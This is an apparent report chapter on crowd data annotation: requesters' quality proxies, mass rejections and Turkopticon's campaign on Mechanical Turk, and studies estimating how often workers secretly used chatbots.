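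Two requesters looked for suspicious patterns, such as a worker who always chose option B. This can catch someone who isn't reading, but how well it works depends on how the correct answers are distributed. If 90% of the posts in a moderation task are harmless, about one in eight batches of 20 will contain only harmless posts, and a careful worker will give the same answer 20 times in a row.

Attention checks ranged from easy questions to difficult puzzles. One requester tried to write checks so obvious that only a person who wasn't reading could fail them, for instance by telling workers which option to choose. Another used a series of checks so difficult that workers wrote back calling its author an "evil genius", though checks like that test puzzle-solving more than attention. One requester had begun using checks after losing trust in workers, and another found that marking them was perhaps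 the most time-consuming part of posting a task.

Even careful workers will eventually fail a fair check. A worker who passes 99% of checks and faces 100 in a day has a 63% chance of failing at least one. If a requester rejects a whole submission for a single failure, that worker will regularly lose pay for tasks done properly. Rothschild and colleagues point out that requesters were demanding unbroken concentration from people who might do this work all day, and doubt that the requesters concentrated that well in their own jobs.

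### When fast work looks careless

Of all the proxies, time spent is the most likely to penalise skilled workers. One requester rejected submissions that took far less time than the research team had judged appropriate after trying the task itself. The team had presumably done the task only a few times, and Rothschild and colleagues argue that someone who draws boxes around objects for a living will be much quicker than a requester who has drawn a few for practice.

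Suppose members of a lab take an average of 60 seconds to draw boxes around the cars in an image. They set the pay at 20 cents an image, which comes to $12 an hour at their own speed, and reject anything that takes less than 30 seconds. An experienced worker needs only 25 seconds, so the lab would reject all her work, however accurate it is.

If she knows about the limit, she can leave each finished image on the screen for five more seconds. She then completes 120 images an hour instead of 144, and her hourly earnings fall from $28.80 to $24, but the boxes are no better. A careless worker can also get around the limit by drawing the boxes anywhere in two seconds and waiting 28 more.

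The lab would do better to treat a fast submission as a reason to look at the boxes. If it mixed gold questions into the task, it could compare the fast workers' accuracy with everyone else's to find out whether speed was a warning sign. The three requesters who had tested their tasks on workers were better placed to set a sensible limit, if their pilots included experienced workers.

### Gold questions and gut feeling

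Several requesters compared submissions with answers they had written themselves. One accepted a submission if it matched these gold answers closely enough, and another used a small set of data labelled by the research team. An answer key may contain errors or cover only part of the task. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects, and two of them stressed that gold labels must be representative of what the project is trying to measure. For example, if all the gold photographs of a street were taken in daylight, a worker who misses pedestrians at night could still score 100%.

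Requesters also relied on instinct. One described the final check on annotations as subjective and more or less ad hoc. Another sorted generated texts into good and bad by hand and found the process annoying. Someone who reads the work can notice problems that filters would miss, such as instructions that everyone has misunderstood. But the requester may also prefer answers that resemble their own, and a worker rejected on instinct has no clear criterion to dispute.

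This habit was still widespread in late 2025, when Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers. Eight looked over a sample of labels to see whether it passed what they called the "sniff test". Seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared labels with gold answers. The researchers did not document or publish the results of their sniff tests, so anyone who later used the data would not know what they had noticed.

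### A minority reading in a majority vote

Some requesters had no answer key and took the most common label as correct. One accepted a label once workers reached a set level of agreement. Others rejected submissions that went against the majority. Rejecting them usually removes mistakes on questions such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but it punishes workers in the minority when people can reasonably interpret a text differently.

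Suppose 20% of a large pool of workers consider a certain post hateful and 80% take it as a joke. The requester collects five labels and rejects any that differ from the majority. A worker who finds the post hateful will be in the majority only if at least two of the other four agree.

- The chance that none of the four agrees is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.
- The chance that exactly one agrees is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, which is also about 41%.

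The requester will mark the worker who finds the post hateful as wrong about 82% of the time, and a worker who takes it as a joke as wrong less than 3% of the time. Collecting more labels widens this gap. With 11 labels, the requester marks the worker who finds the post hateful as wrong about 97% of the time.

A few posts like this can affect a worker's access to jobs. If a worker holds the 20% view on three posts in every 100, and requesters accept all their other labels, their approval rate will settle at around 97.5%, too low for the requester who asked for 98%. The finished dataset would also label about six out of 100 such posts as hateful, and nobody reading it could tell that a fifth of the workers had considered each of the 100 hateful.

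The calculation assumes that everyone answers honestly and independently. But a worker who expects to be outvoted has the same reason as Gonzalo in Venezuela to give the majority's answer instead. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in research on data workers in the Global South, who guessed what the requester wanted because they might otherwise not be paid. The paper calls this "performative alignment".

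### What the review of 346 papers adds

*The Consensus Trap* covers 346 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues, as Denton and colleagues did, that majority votes can erase the views of smaller groups. It blames this on machine-learning researchers' habit of treating disagreement as noise to remove.

A Stanford project on "jury learning" trained software to predict how each individual annotator would respond, instead of merging their labels. A user could then choose a jury, for instance one with more women, and see how it would probably have voted. Changing the jury altered 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. One of the researchers told VentureBeat, in *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, that about 40% of the labels in a popular toxicity dataset would flip if a different random set of annotators labelled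 it again. So few people voted on each comment that the result depended heavily on who they were.

Both figures concern contested comments and would be much lower for bicycles. The review takes its numbers from papers that used different methods, and it left out journals and most work in other languages. Its claim that teams can reach high agreement only by eliminating divergent annotators or labels is too strong, because a team can also raise agreement by fixing an unclear instruction, as happened with scratches on cars in the Sofia alignment meetings.

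Requesters should not necessarily keep every disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) say that efforts to amplify overlooked views have made significant contributions, but argue that key questions remain about how to justify these efforts. They propose asking at each stage of a project what there is to learn from disagreement. Differing opinions about a joke may all be worth recording, whereas differing counts of the cars in a photograph mean that at least one person miscounted.

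### Why requesters seldom planned for diversity

In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) asked AI practitioners about annotator diversity in 16 interviews and a survey of 44 people. The practitioners had nuanced ideas about what diversity could mean, but they rarely designed their data collection around it, even though the mix of annotators may affect the labels.

Many requesters could not see how annotators were hired, and they found it hard to decide which differences between annotators mattered for a particular task. Someone labelling street photographs may need to know the local road signs, but it is less obvious whose views on sarcasm a chatbot company should collect. Kapania and colleagues also describe widespread resistance to considering these differences. They trace it to the belief that data should be neutral and objective, which implies that a label is defective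 if it changes with the person who gives it.

Requesters who did want variety faced other obstacles. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a practitioner who wanted annotators with different backgrounds and beliefs but said that asking about these might be illegal in some countries. Another offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans, and still had trouble recruiting them. Filtering workers by country on a platform is easier, but it doesn't show their beliefs or training.

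These studies support one another, but their research teams overlap. Ding Wang worked on both Indian studies and co-wrote *The Problems with Proxies*, *A hunt for the Snark* and *The Consensus Trap*. The agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from five unconnected teams.

### Do the proxies measure anything?

Rothschild and colleagues conclude that the proxies lack both construct reliability (consistency) and construct validity (measuring the right thing). They take these two standards from Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who had adapted them from the social sciences.

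English fluency is their clearest example of poor reliability. Some requesters accepted the platform's label for a worker's language skills, while others admitted anyone in a mainly English-speaking country. The same Swede could therefore count as fluent for one requester but not for another.

The argument is less convincing for approval rates. Two requesters who look up the same worker at the same time will see the same rate, even if one requires 95% and the other 99%. They may need different levels of quality, just as two universities can ask for different grades in the same exam. The rate is unreliable because it would have been different if the worker had happened to choose other requesters.

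The study shows that requesters had little evidence that their proxies were valid, but it did not test the proxies. An approval rate of 98% might predict good work quite well despite its faults. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to several hundred workers with different approval rates, checking the answers independently, and seeing whether workers above the threshold did better. The same experiment would show how many good workers each filter excluded.

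Reliability and validity can also conflict. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was labelling trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. The team couldn't agree whether to count an exchange full of interruptions once or several times, so it began labelling longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. Three references to a woman wanting sex might then count as one. The researcher knew that repetition could influence a jury, but the team accepted a less complete measure to get a more consistent one.

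The researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues often prioritized agreement between annotators even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality, partly because they felt they needed a high agreement score for others to accept the data.

Asking the same worker the same question twice would help a requester distinguish a minority view from carelessness before rejecting anyone. If a worker calls a post hateful in March and again in May, the label probably reflects a settled view. A changed answer is a poor reason to penalise a worker, as the platforms in Venezuela did. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting this kind of test.

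### Finding the cause before blaming the worker

A label that fails a check may be the requester's fault. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications, sort the causes of bad labels into five kinds. The first, which they call error, is that the worker did not follow the instructions. The instructions may also be ambiguous, the data may lack the information needed to answer, or the question may depend on personal values. Finally, the label may come from the wrong kind of annotator, as when software answers a question about human preferences.

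One of the requesters interviewed had asked platform workers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. He had to decide whether to remove the formatting code from the pages. Leaving it in would have made the text hard to read, but removing it risked losing the bold type and larger lettering that had made some warnings clear. Without that formatting, even a careful worker might have called a warning easy to miss and disagreed with a gold answer based on the original page.

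Rejecting workers makes sense only for the first of the five causes, and even then the worker may have made an honest mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which annotation managers saw widespread disagreement, assumed the workers had erred, and refused to pay many of them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the next group of workers would disagree just as much. An "impossible to tell" button would have given the managers better information and taken almost no effort to add.

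### Proposed remedies

Rothschild and colleagues suggest six ideas for further study: common standards for proxies, disclosure of the criteria, a role for workers in designing them, independent audits, a right of appeal, and pay for qualification tests.

Many requesters made workers complete unpaid screening tasks, sometimes to prove a skill they had already proved elsewhere. The simplest remedy is to pay for these tests. At $12 an hour, a five-minute test would cost $1 per applicant, or $300 for 300 applicants. A requester who had to pay that might keep the test short or accept a result from a similar task.

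Common standards carry more risk. At present, a worker with a 97% approval rate can't take jobs that require 98% but can still take those that require 95%. If every requester required 98%, that worker would be shut out entirely, even though the threshold would be no more valid than it is now. Any common standard would first need the kind of testing that nobody in the study had done.

Some checks stop working if requesters disclose them. A requester who reveals which questions are gold questions can no longer use them, and a cheat who knows the minimum time can wait that long before submitting. Requesters have no such reason to hide the required approval rate or the rule for settling disagreements. After a rejection, the requester could also name the item that failed and the answer they expected. The worker could then use an appeal to contest the rejection, although an appeal would achieve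 little if the same requester decided it.

Munir and colleagues, like Denton and colleagues, want annotators' individual answers kept. This would protect workers' pay only if requesters also stopped rejecting workers for being outvoted. Jury learning goes further, but a company that dislikes one jury's decision can choose another, and the annotators whose answers trained the software have no say in that choice.

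Rothschild and colleagues put more hope in requesters than in platforms, because platforms had resisted earlier campaigns by workers. They suggest research conferences as one place to start. This suits their interviewees, since most were researchers and many had learned from colleagues, advisers or published papers. Reviewers who now expect a high agreement figure could instead ask how many workers a project excluded or refused to pay, and why. Reviewers would not have this influence over companies that never submit their data to a conference.

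## Mass rejections on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the workers' response

Some of the requesters Rothschild and colleagues interviewed accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% or 99%. On Mechanical Turk, a worker could fall below those thresholds in a day if a single requester rejected a large batch of their tasks. Workers called this a mass rejection. Turkopticon, the group that grew out of the browser add-on of the same name, found that mass rejections were the issue workers cared about most, as its founders had found ten years earlier.

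### What a rejection did

Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, as it stood in July 2026, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause". Neither the agreement nor Amazon's *Acceptable Use Policy* defined good cause. A rejection cancelled the worker's payment but left the labels with the requester, who owned them as soon as the worker had done the task. An earlier copy of the agreement had the same wording on ownership.

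Amazon Mechanical Turk advised requesters to reject work only when a worker was clearly making no effort, and considered it inappropriate to penalise someone for misreading a task or following unclear instructions. But this was only a recommendation, and under the agreement Amazon was not responsible for resolving disputes between workers and requesters.

A worker could still ask the requester to reverse a rejection. The requester could reverse it only within 30 days of the worker submitting the task, and had to pay both the worker's reward and Amazon's fee. If a requester rejected a task on day 29, the worker had only one day to object.

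Requesters could also block workers. According to Amazon's *CreateWorkerBlock*, a requester could block up to 100,000 people and record a reason for each block that the worker did not see. Amazon wrote in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* that it investigated workers with frequent blocks or rejections and suspended any who were not using human intelligence. Amazon's *How do I resolve issues with my Mechanical Turk account?* states that suspended workers could appeal by email, but Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) reports that workers had no formal way to contest a rejection.

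### How long it took to recover

According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a worker's approval rate was the percentage of submitted tasks that requesters had approved, given as a whole number. Amazon set the rate at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 tasks, because a single early rejection would otherwise have changed it by several points. A newcomer with one rejection in 50 tasks had a rate of 100% rather than 98%. Requesters could hide a task from anyone below their threshold, so workers whose rate had fallen could not see all the jobs they were missing.

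Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and a requester then rejects 50 more. Her approval rate falls from 100% to 1,000/1,050, or about 95.2%. The number of tasks she must have submitted in total to regain a given rate is:

total tasks needed = rejected tasks / (1 − required approval rate)

To reach a 98% approval rate, she needs 50/0.02, or 2,500, tasks in total. She has already submitted 1,050, so she needs another 1,450 approvals without a rejection. For 99%, she needs 5,000 in total, or another 3,950. The same 50 rejections lower the approval rate far more for someone with a short record.

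| Approved tasks beforehand | Rate after 50 rejections | Further approvals to reach 98% | Further approvals to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.0% | 2,250 | 4,750 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 1,450 | 3,950 |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 0 | 1,950 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

Amazon does not explain in its documentation how it rounded the rate. If it rounded to the nearest whole number, 97.5% would have counted as 98%, and the worker with 1,000 approvals would have needed 950 more instead of 1,450.

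Each approval counted the same whether the task paid one cent or five dollars, so the quickest way to recover was to do many short tasks for requesters who accepted workers with a 95% approval rate. These tasks were often the worst paid. If the 3,950 tasks take 30 seconds each and pay 3 cents, the worker spends about 33 hours earning $118.50, or $3.60 an hour. If she could earn $9 an hour before the rejections, she loses about $178. By comparison, she lost only $5 in pay for the 50 rejected tasks if they paid 10 cents each.

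Many requesters also required a minimum number of past approvals, so new workers did badly paid tasks to reach it. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, a 2021 study of this work, quotes a forum's advice to concentrate on "approval milestones rather than $$$" for the first 1,000 tasks. It also cites a finding that 80% of the tasks open to new users paid less than 10 cents.

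Workers quoted by Turkopticon say their ratings recover slowly after rejections. One had an excellent rating until a requester rejected every task they had submitted. After six months and thousands of tasks without another rejection, the rating was still below 99%. Another worker's rating fell to 96% after 57 rejections, and the worker expected to need 5,000 more tasks to return to 99%. This worker had asked the requester whether a blurry but recognisable tiger should count as a tiger, but received no answer.

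A third worker, who had just joined, had eight rejections and expected to need 7,000 or 8,000 approvals to reach a 99% approval rate. By Amazon's definition, 792 would have been enough. Turkopticon altered the quotation to protect the worker's identity, so the error may not be the worker's.

### Workers' reviews of requesters

Amazon gave requesters a rating for every worker, but workers initially had no comparable record of requesters. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman began Turkopticon in 2008 as a class project to draw attention to this imbalance. In *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, Silberman and Irani (2016) trace the project to workers' reports of low pay, slow pay, poor communication and arbitrary rejections. They asked workers what they would want in a "Workers' Bill of Rights" and designed the tool around points on which the 67 respondents agreed.

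The Turkopticon add-on placed a button beside each requester's name in Amazon's task listings and highlighted requesters with reviews. Workers could read the reviews before accepting a task and fill in a short survey about the requester after finishing it. Irani and Silberman argued in *Turkopticon* (2013) that Mechanical Turk relied on keeping workers invisible. They presented the tool as a way for workers to make their dealings with employers public and to help one another.

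At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon, according to Irani's (2025) later history of the project, *Turkopticon*. Workers could now avoid requesters that had mistreated others, but only after someone had been mistreated and posted a warning. Sherry Stanley, who later became the project's lead organiser, did about 80 tasks for one requester, then paused to wait for approvals and found that the requester had rejected them all. She looked at Turkopticon only after the rejections, and found that many workers had reported the same thing.

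A bad review could not recover Stanley's pay or repair her approval rate, and leaving one was risky. One worker told Turkopticon that a requester had found a reviewer's real name and threatened to report her to the authorities for harassment after she left bad reviews and contacted the requester's research ethics board. Díaz and colleagues also report that requesters could, without consequences, block workers who gave them feedback.

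After ten years, Irani concluded that reviews had not led workers to organise against the causes of their complaints. Amazon had changed nothing, and in her view it was relying on Turkopticon's volunteers to look after workers for free. Many volunteers were exhausted. In 2019 she and Silberman invited every past reviewer to a series of workshops, which 40 workers attended. A committee with members in the United States, Britain and Venezuela then took over, and only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions.

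### The petition to Amazon

The committee surveyed workers in 2020 to choose its first campaign. Workers disagreed sharply about some questions, such as what a fair minimum wage would be, but the overwhelming majority of respondents wanted mass rejections to stop. The resulting petition, Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, made two demands:

- When a requester rejected all work, Amazon should limit how many of the rejections affected a worker's approval rate, for example to ten a day.
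- Amazon should consult a coalition of worker forums about improving the platform.

The petition's demands were modest. It accepted that some workers deserved rejections, and it did not ask Amazon to make requesters pay for the rejected tasks. Under a limit of ten, the worker with 1,000 approvals and 50 rejections would have had an approval rate of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%, provided Amazon excluded the other 40 rejections. She would have lost $5 but kept her access to better work.

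The limit would have protected newcomers less well. For a worker with 200 approvals, ten rejections would lower the rate to 95.2%. A requester could also have done the full damage by rejecting ten tasks a day for five days. But the proposal would have dealt with the sudden mass rejections that workers complained about most. The petition argued that it would help requesters too, because workers would be quicker to accept tasks from an unknown requester if a mass rejection could not ruin their ratings.

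The petition collected over 500 signatures in less than a month. Krista Pawloski, one of Turkopticon's organisers, said it had a few thousand by the time the group took it to Amazon. Turkopticon's *Newsletter 17* (2022) describes a half-hour meeting at which Amazon's representatives listened, said little and promised nothing. At a later meeting, the organisers brought along a worker whose rating had fallen so far that she could no longer find work on the platform. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records.

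### The AI Insights case

In August 2022, a requester called AI Insights rejected every task in a batch. Irani puts the number at 70,000, while Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* gives more than 75,000. Workers had thought the job was safe because the requester had a 99% approval rating, which reflected only how it had treated earlier work.

Irani describes these as penny tasks. At one cent each, the whole batch was worth only about $700, divided among many workers. The damage to their approval rates hurt them more, and some could find little work afterwards.

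Workers emailed AI Insights and Amazon, and some requesters joined them in appealing to Amazon on Twitter. Turkopticon reports that some workers received Amazon's usual reply, "we don't get involved in disputes between workers and requesters", and others received none. After the 30-day limit for reversing the rejections had passed, several workers wrote on a forum that their AI Insights rejections had been overturned, according to Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers*. If they were right, somebody could change a record after the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with what Amazon told Pawloski.

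About six months after the rejections, Amazon representatives told Turkopticon that the rejections were unfair and had been caused by a coding error. One asked whether the organisers knew what name AI Insights was now using. Amazon still refused to compensate the workers. This account comes from Turkopticon, which Irani helped to run, but it would be hard to argue that a requester had good cause for rejections caused by its own faulty code.

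The 2026 agreement gave Amazon one way to make a requester pay. If Amazon terminated the requester's account, finished tasks still awaiting review would count as accepted, and the workers would be paid. The clause did not cover tasks the requester had already rejected, so it would not have helped workers whose requester rejected everything immediately, as AI Insights had done.

### The campaign after the closure

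Amazon stopped admitting new customers to Mechanical Turk on July 30, 2026, and announced in late August that it would close the platform. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of workers saw the banner with the news, and that most of the workers she encountered heard it from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email two days later. It had not adopted the limit on rejections that the petition requested by then, and in its closure notice it cited only "an assessment" of its services as the reason for the decision.

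Amazon Mechanical Turk promised to approve any finished tasks that requesters had not reviewed by the October deadline. Workers can view their transaction history until January 28, 2027. The platform's closure FAQs give no way to appeal earlier rejections or transfer an approval rate to another platform, so the months workers spent rebuilding their ratings may not help them elsewhere.

Turkopticon had more success with suspended accounts. Pawloski writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article for In These Times, that the group helped more than 1,000 workers whom Amazon had suspended by mistake. One had lost her account for two weeks because she and her son used the same wifi network. Amazon had made these suspensions itself and could reverse them without overruling a paying customer. Since 2024 the group has campaigned for data workers on all platforms.

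### Rejection as a defence against fraud

A requester who could never refuse payment would be easy to cheat. Suppose a task pays 15 cents and takes a careful worker one minute, which comes to $9 an hour. Someone who clicked at random every three seconds could submit 1,200 tasks in an hour and collect $180. The requester could block this person after noticing, but would still have to pay for the useless answers already submitted. The person would also keep a good approval rate to show the next requester.

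Workers also benefit when requesters can identify cheats, since a requester that loses money to cheats may pay honest workers less or stop posting tasks. But approval rates help requesters identify cheats only if most rejections are deserved.

Many undeserved rejections happen without malice. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 comments by Mechanical Turk workers and traced unfair rejections to poorly designed tasks, unclear instructions and technical errors, as well as to malicious requesters. Software can also reject work without anyone looking at it. Silberman and Irani describe requesters' programs that post a task to two workers, send it to a third if the answers differ, and pay only the two who agree.

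CloudResearch's *New Safety Feature* describes a simple precaution in the company's software for running studies on Mechanical Turk. Workers often enter a secret code to prove that they have finished a study, and the software used to reject wrong codes automatically. CloudResearch ended this, so a researcher had to reject each one by hand within the approval period, normally seven days, or Amazon would pay the worker.

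### Other ways to handle disputed work

Paid rework suits honest misunderstandings. If the animal-photo requester had wanted blurry tigers marked as tigers, it could have explained the rule and paid a little extra for corrections, without affecting anyone's approval rate. Rework would waste money on a bot, which would send back more random answers.

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that unexplained rejections frustrated the workers it surveyed, who also preferred reasonable, reliable payments to very high but uncertain ones. A requester might need only one sentence to explain the rejection of an entire batch, and writing it could reveal a faulty answer key. But an explanation does not help workers much if they have no time to respond. Amazon could have given every worker the same chance to object by counting the 30 days for a reversal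 from the rejection instead of the submission.

Workers could also challenge a rejection and discuss it with the requester on TurkerView, a website unconnected to Amazon. According to TurkerView's *Building Bridges*, the site could generate the file that a requester needed to upload to Amazon to approve the work after all. This made it easier to correct an honest mistake, but the requester could ignore the dispute.

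The *Participation Agreement* allowed workers to take disputes with Amazon to independent arbitration or small claims court. They had to bring their cases individually, and Amazon limited its liability to the fees it had earned from each worker's tasks in the previous 12 months. A worker who had lost a few dollars in pay and a good approval rate therefore had little to gain from a claim.

An independent reviewer with the power to order payment would avoid these problems, but checking one disputed penny task would cost more than the task was worth. Mass rejections are cheaper to review per task because the reviewer can judge the whole batch from a sample. If a reviewer had picked 100 of the 70,000 AI Insights tasks at random and spent two minutes on each, the review would have taken less than three and a half hours. If 90 of the 100 had been correct, the requester could not plausibly have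 justified rejecting everything.

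## Cheating, unclear instructions and hidden chatbot use as causes of bad data

Requesters who reject work unfairly are often reacting to a real problem. Some workers click at random or submit machine-written text, and a requester who receives only the finished answer can't see how the worker produced it. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made cheating harder to detect since late 2022, because a worker can now submit a fluent answer to a question they haven't read.

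### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how many crowd workers used chatbots to do their tasks. Around June 1, 2023, the researchers offered Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, which they expected to take four minutes. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people retell it, for which a chatbot's summary would be useless. The instructions did not mention chatbots. Forty-four workers wrote 48 summaries, and the researchers kept 46 after removing duplicates.

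The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find the machine-written summaries. The training examples were summaries people had written for the 2019 study and 320 summaries ChatGPT had written from the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99% of the time in tests on summaries it had not seen. A general-purpose detector recognised only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

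The estimate depended on how certain the classifier had to be. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%, 95% confidence interval 31% to 61%) as more likely than not to be synthetic. It gave 15 summaries (33%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 45%) a probability of at least 98%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, since one that mislabelled 30% of human-written summaries would still get all five right about one time in six. Workers had pasted something into the other 41, but at the stricter threshold the classifier labelled 26 of these as human. Many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract, so a requester who treated pasting as proof of cheating would have rejected their work too.

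Summarising is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these percentages say little about tasks such as drawing boxes around cars.

### Asking workers not to use chatbots

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They estimated that about a third of the 168 workers who had no instructions about chatbots used one. They then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine groups, combining different requests with obstacles to copying the text. The table gives the estimated share of summaries written with a chatbot.

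| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use chatbots with an obstacle to using them cut estimated use by almost half. The summaries classified as chatbot-written kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than those classified as human (40% compared with 31%), but they were also much more alike. Among the summaries classified as human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer keywords, perhaps because the request stopped some workers from using a chatbot for light help that the classifier would have missed.

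Only 11 of the 31 workers identified as chatbot users by the researchers' strictest checks admitted using one. Even so, Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating chatbot use with cheating. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that Mechanical Turk and Prolific prohibited AI tools, but a requester who wants unaided writing can also easily say so in the task.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

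Two years later, chatbot use appeared to differ greatly between the two platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both. They flagged people who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting strongly suggested it. This included 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk.

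The samples were small, and four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin could not confirm any individual case of chatbot use, and some Mechanical Turk workers may have reported it only because they were answering at random. Neither problem plausibly explains the whole gap between the platforms.

Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98%. Several of the 52 requesters relied on that cutoff, but on Mechanical Turk it let in a group in which five out of six people appeared to have used a chatbot. The same cutoff would have shut out a careful worker whose rating had fallen to 95% after a mass rejection.

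Fully automated answers seem to be rarer. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers were so poor that they looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than automated answers did.

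Prolific built the detector, funded this study, and employs Gordon and one other author, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders could not check the results because Prolific had not released the detector.

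*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, gives much higher figures. The share of participants who failed its tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people the researchers tested in person. If 2.4% of human participants online also failed, about 4% of respondents on the best platform would still be automated. But people may pay less attention at home than when sitting near a researcher, and so fail more often even without using AI.

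Researchers have been too quick to blame software for bad data before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses in their sample came from humans. Later papers dispute this and attribute most poor answers to people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

Workers may use chatbots for reasons other than saving effort. Stanford GSB describes a survey of Prolific users in which about two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Those who had most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts. A worker writing in a second language might consider this no different from using a spellchecker, but a requester studying how people write would have to discard the answer.

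### How well the usual checks work

Requesters mostly judge suspicious answers by eye. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Of those 44, 28 cited an "AI-like" style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Seventeen had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. The survey did not ask respondents to refrain from using generative AI, and nine of the 155 said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

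A minimum completion time would have caught few of the people Xu and Malkin suspected. The suspected group took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Their comprehension question did somewhat better. Of the 46 people they suspected in the groups that could copy and paste, 67% answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the other 153. But if they had rejected everyone who got it wrong, they would have rejected about 15 suspected chatbot users and 14 people they had no reason to suspect.

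When Xu and Malkin disabled copying altogether for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they still estimated that at least 27.5% used a chatbot. The restriction also had a drawback. 29% of the workers gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, apparently because some who could no longer paste an answer preferred not to write one.

Even a good check can wrongly flag many honest workers if few workers cheat. Suppose a requester screens 1,000 workers with a check that detects 90% of chatbot users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

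- If 8% use a chatbot, the check flags 72 users and 46 other people, so 39% of those flagged are innocent.
- If 84% use one, it flags 756 users and eight other people, so about 1% are innocent.

The requester doesn't know the true share in advance, and it seems to vary greatly between platforms. A rejection rule that was fairly safe on Mechanical Turk in 2025 could have been very unfair on Prolific.

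### Errors that begin with the requester

Catching every annotator who cheats would not eliminate bad data, because requesters cause some of it themselves. In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) describe two versions of a scenario in which a research group asks for annotations representing "a good output from a chatbot". In the first, the group gives no further instructions, so annotators have to guess what it wants and their results are inconsistent. In the second, the group clearly tells annotators not to use ChatGPT, but several do so anyway. The data may be equally poor in both versions, but the group must rewrite its instructions in the first and deal with the annotators in the second.

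The causes can also combine. An annotator with only the vague instruction might use ChatGPT, believing this is how to find a good chatbot output. Low pay can make a worker careless, so the worker and the requester share responsibility. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also allow for problems that are nobody's fault, such as words with more than one reasonable meaning.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski trace many failures to tasks that give annotators more or less freedom than the requester intended. In SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, annotators were supposed to write varied questions in their own words. But Zhu and Rzeszotarski argue that the passages, all written in an encyclopedia's style, were so alike that annotators asked similar questions. If they are right, varying the passages would have helped more than finding more imaginative annotators.

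In their position paper, Zhu and Rzeszotarski find at least as many kinds of requester error as annotator error in the literature. They don't measure how often each kind occurs, so one common kind of carelessness could spoil more labels than ten rare design faults.

### Experiments on instructions and pay

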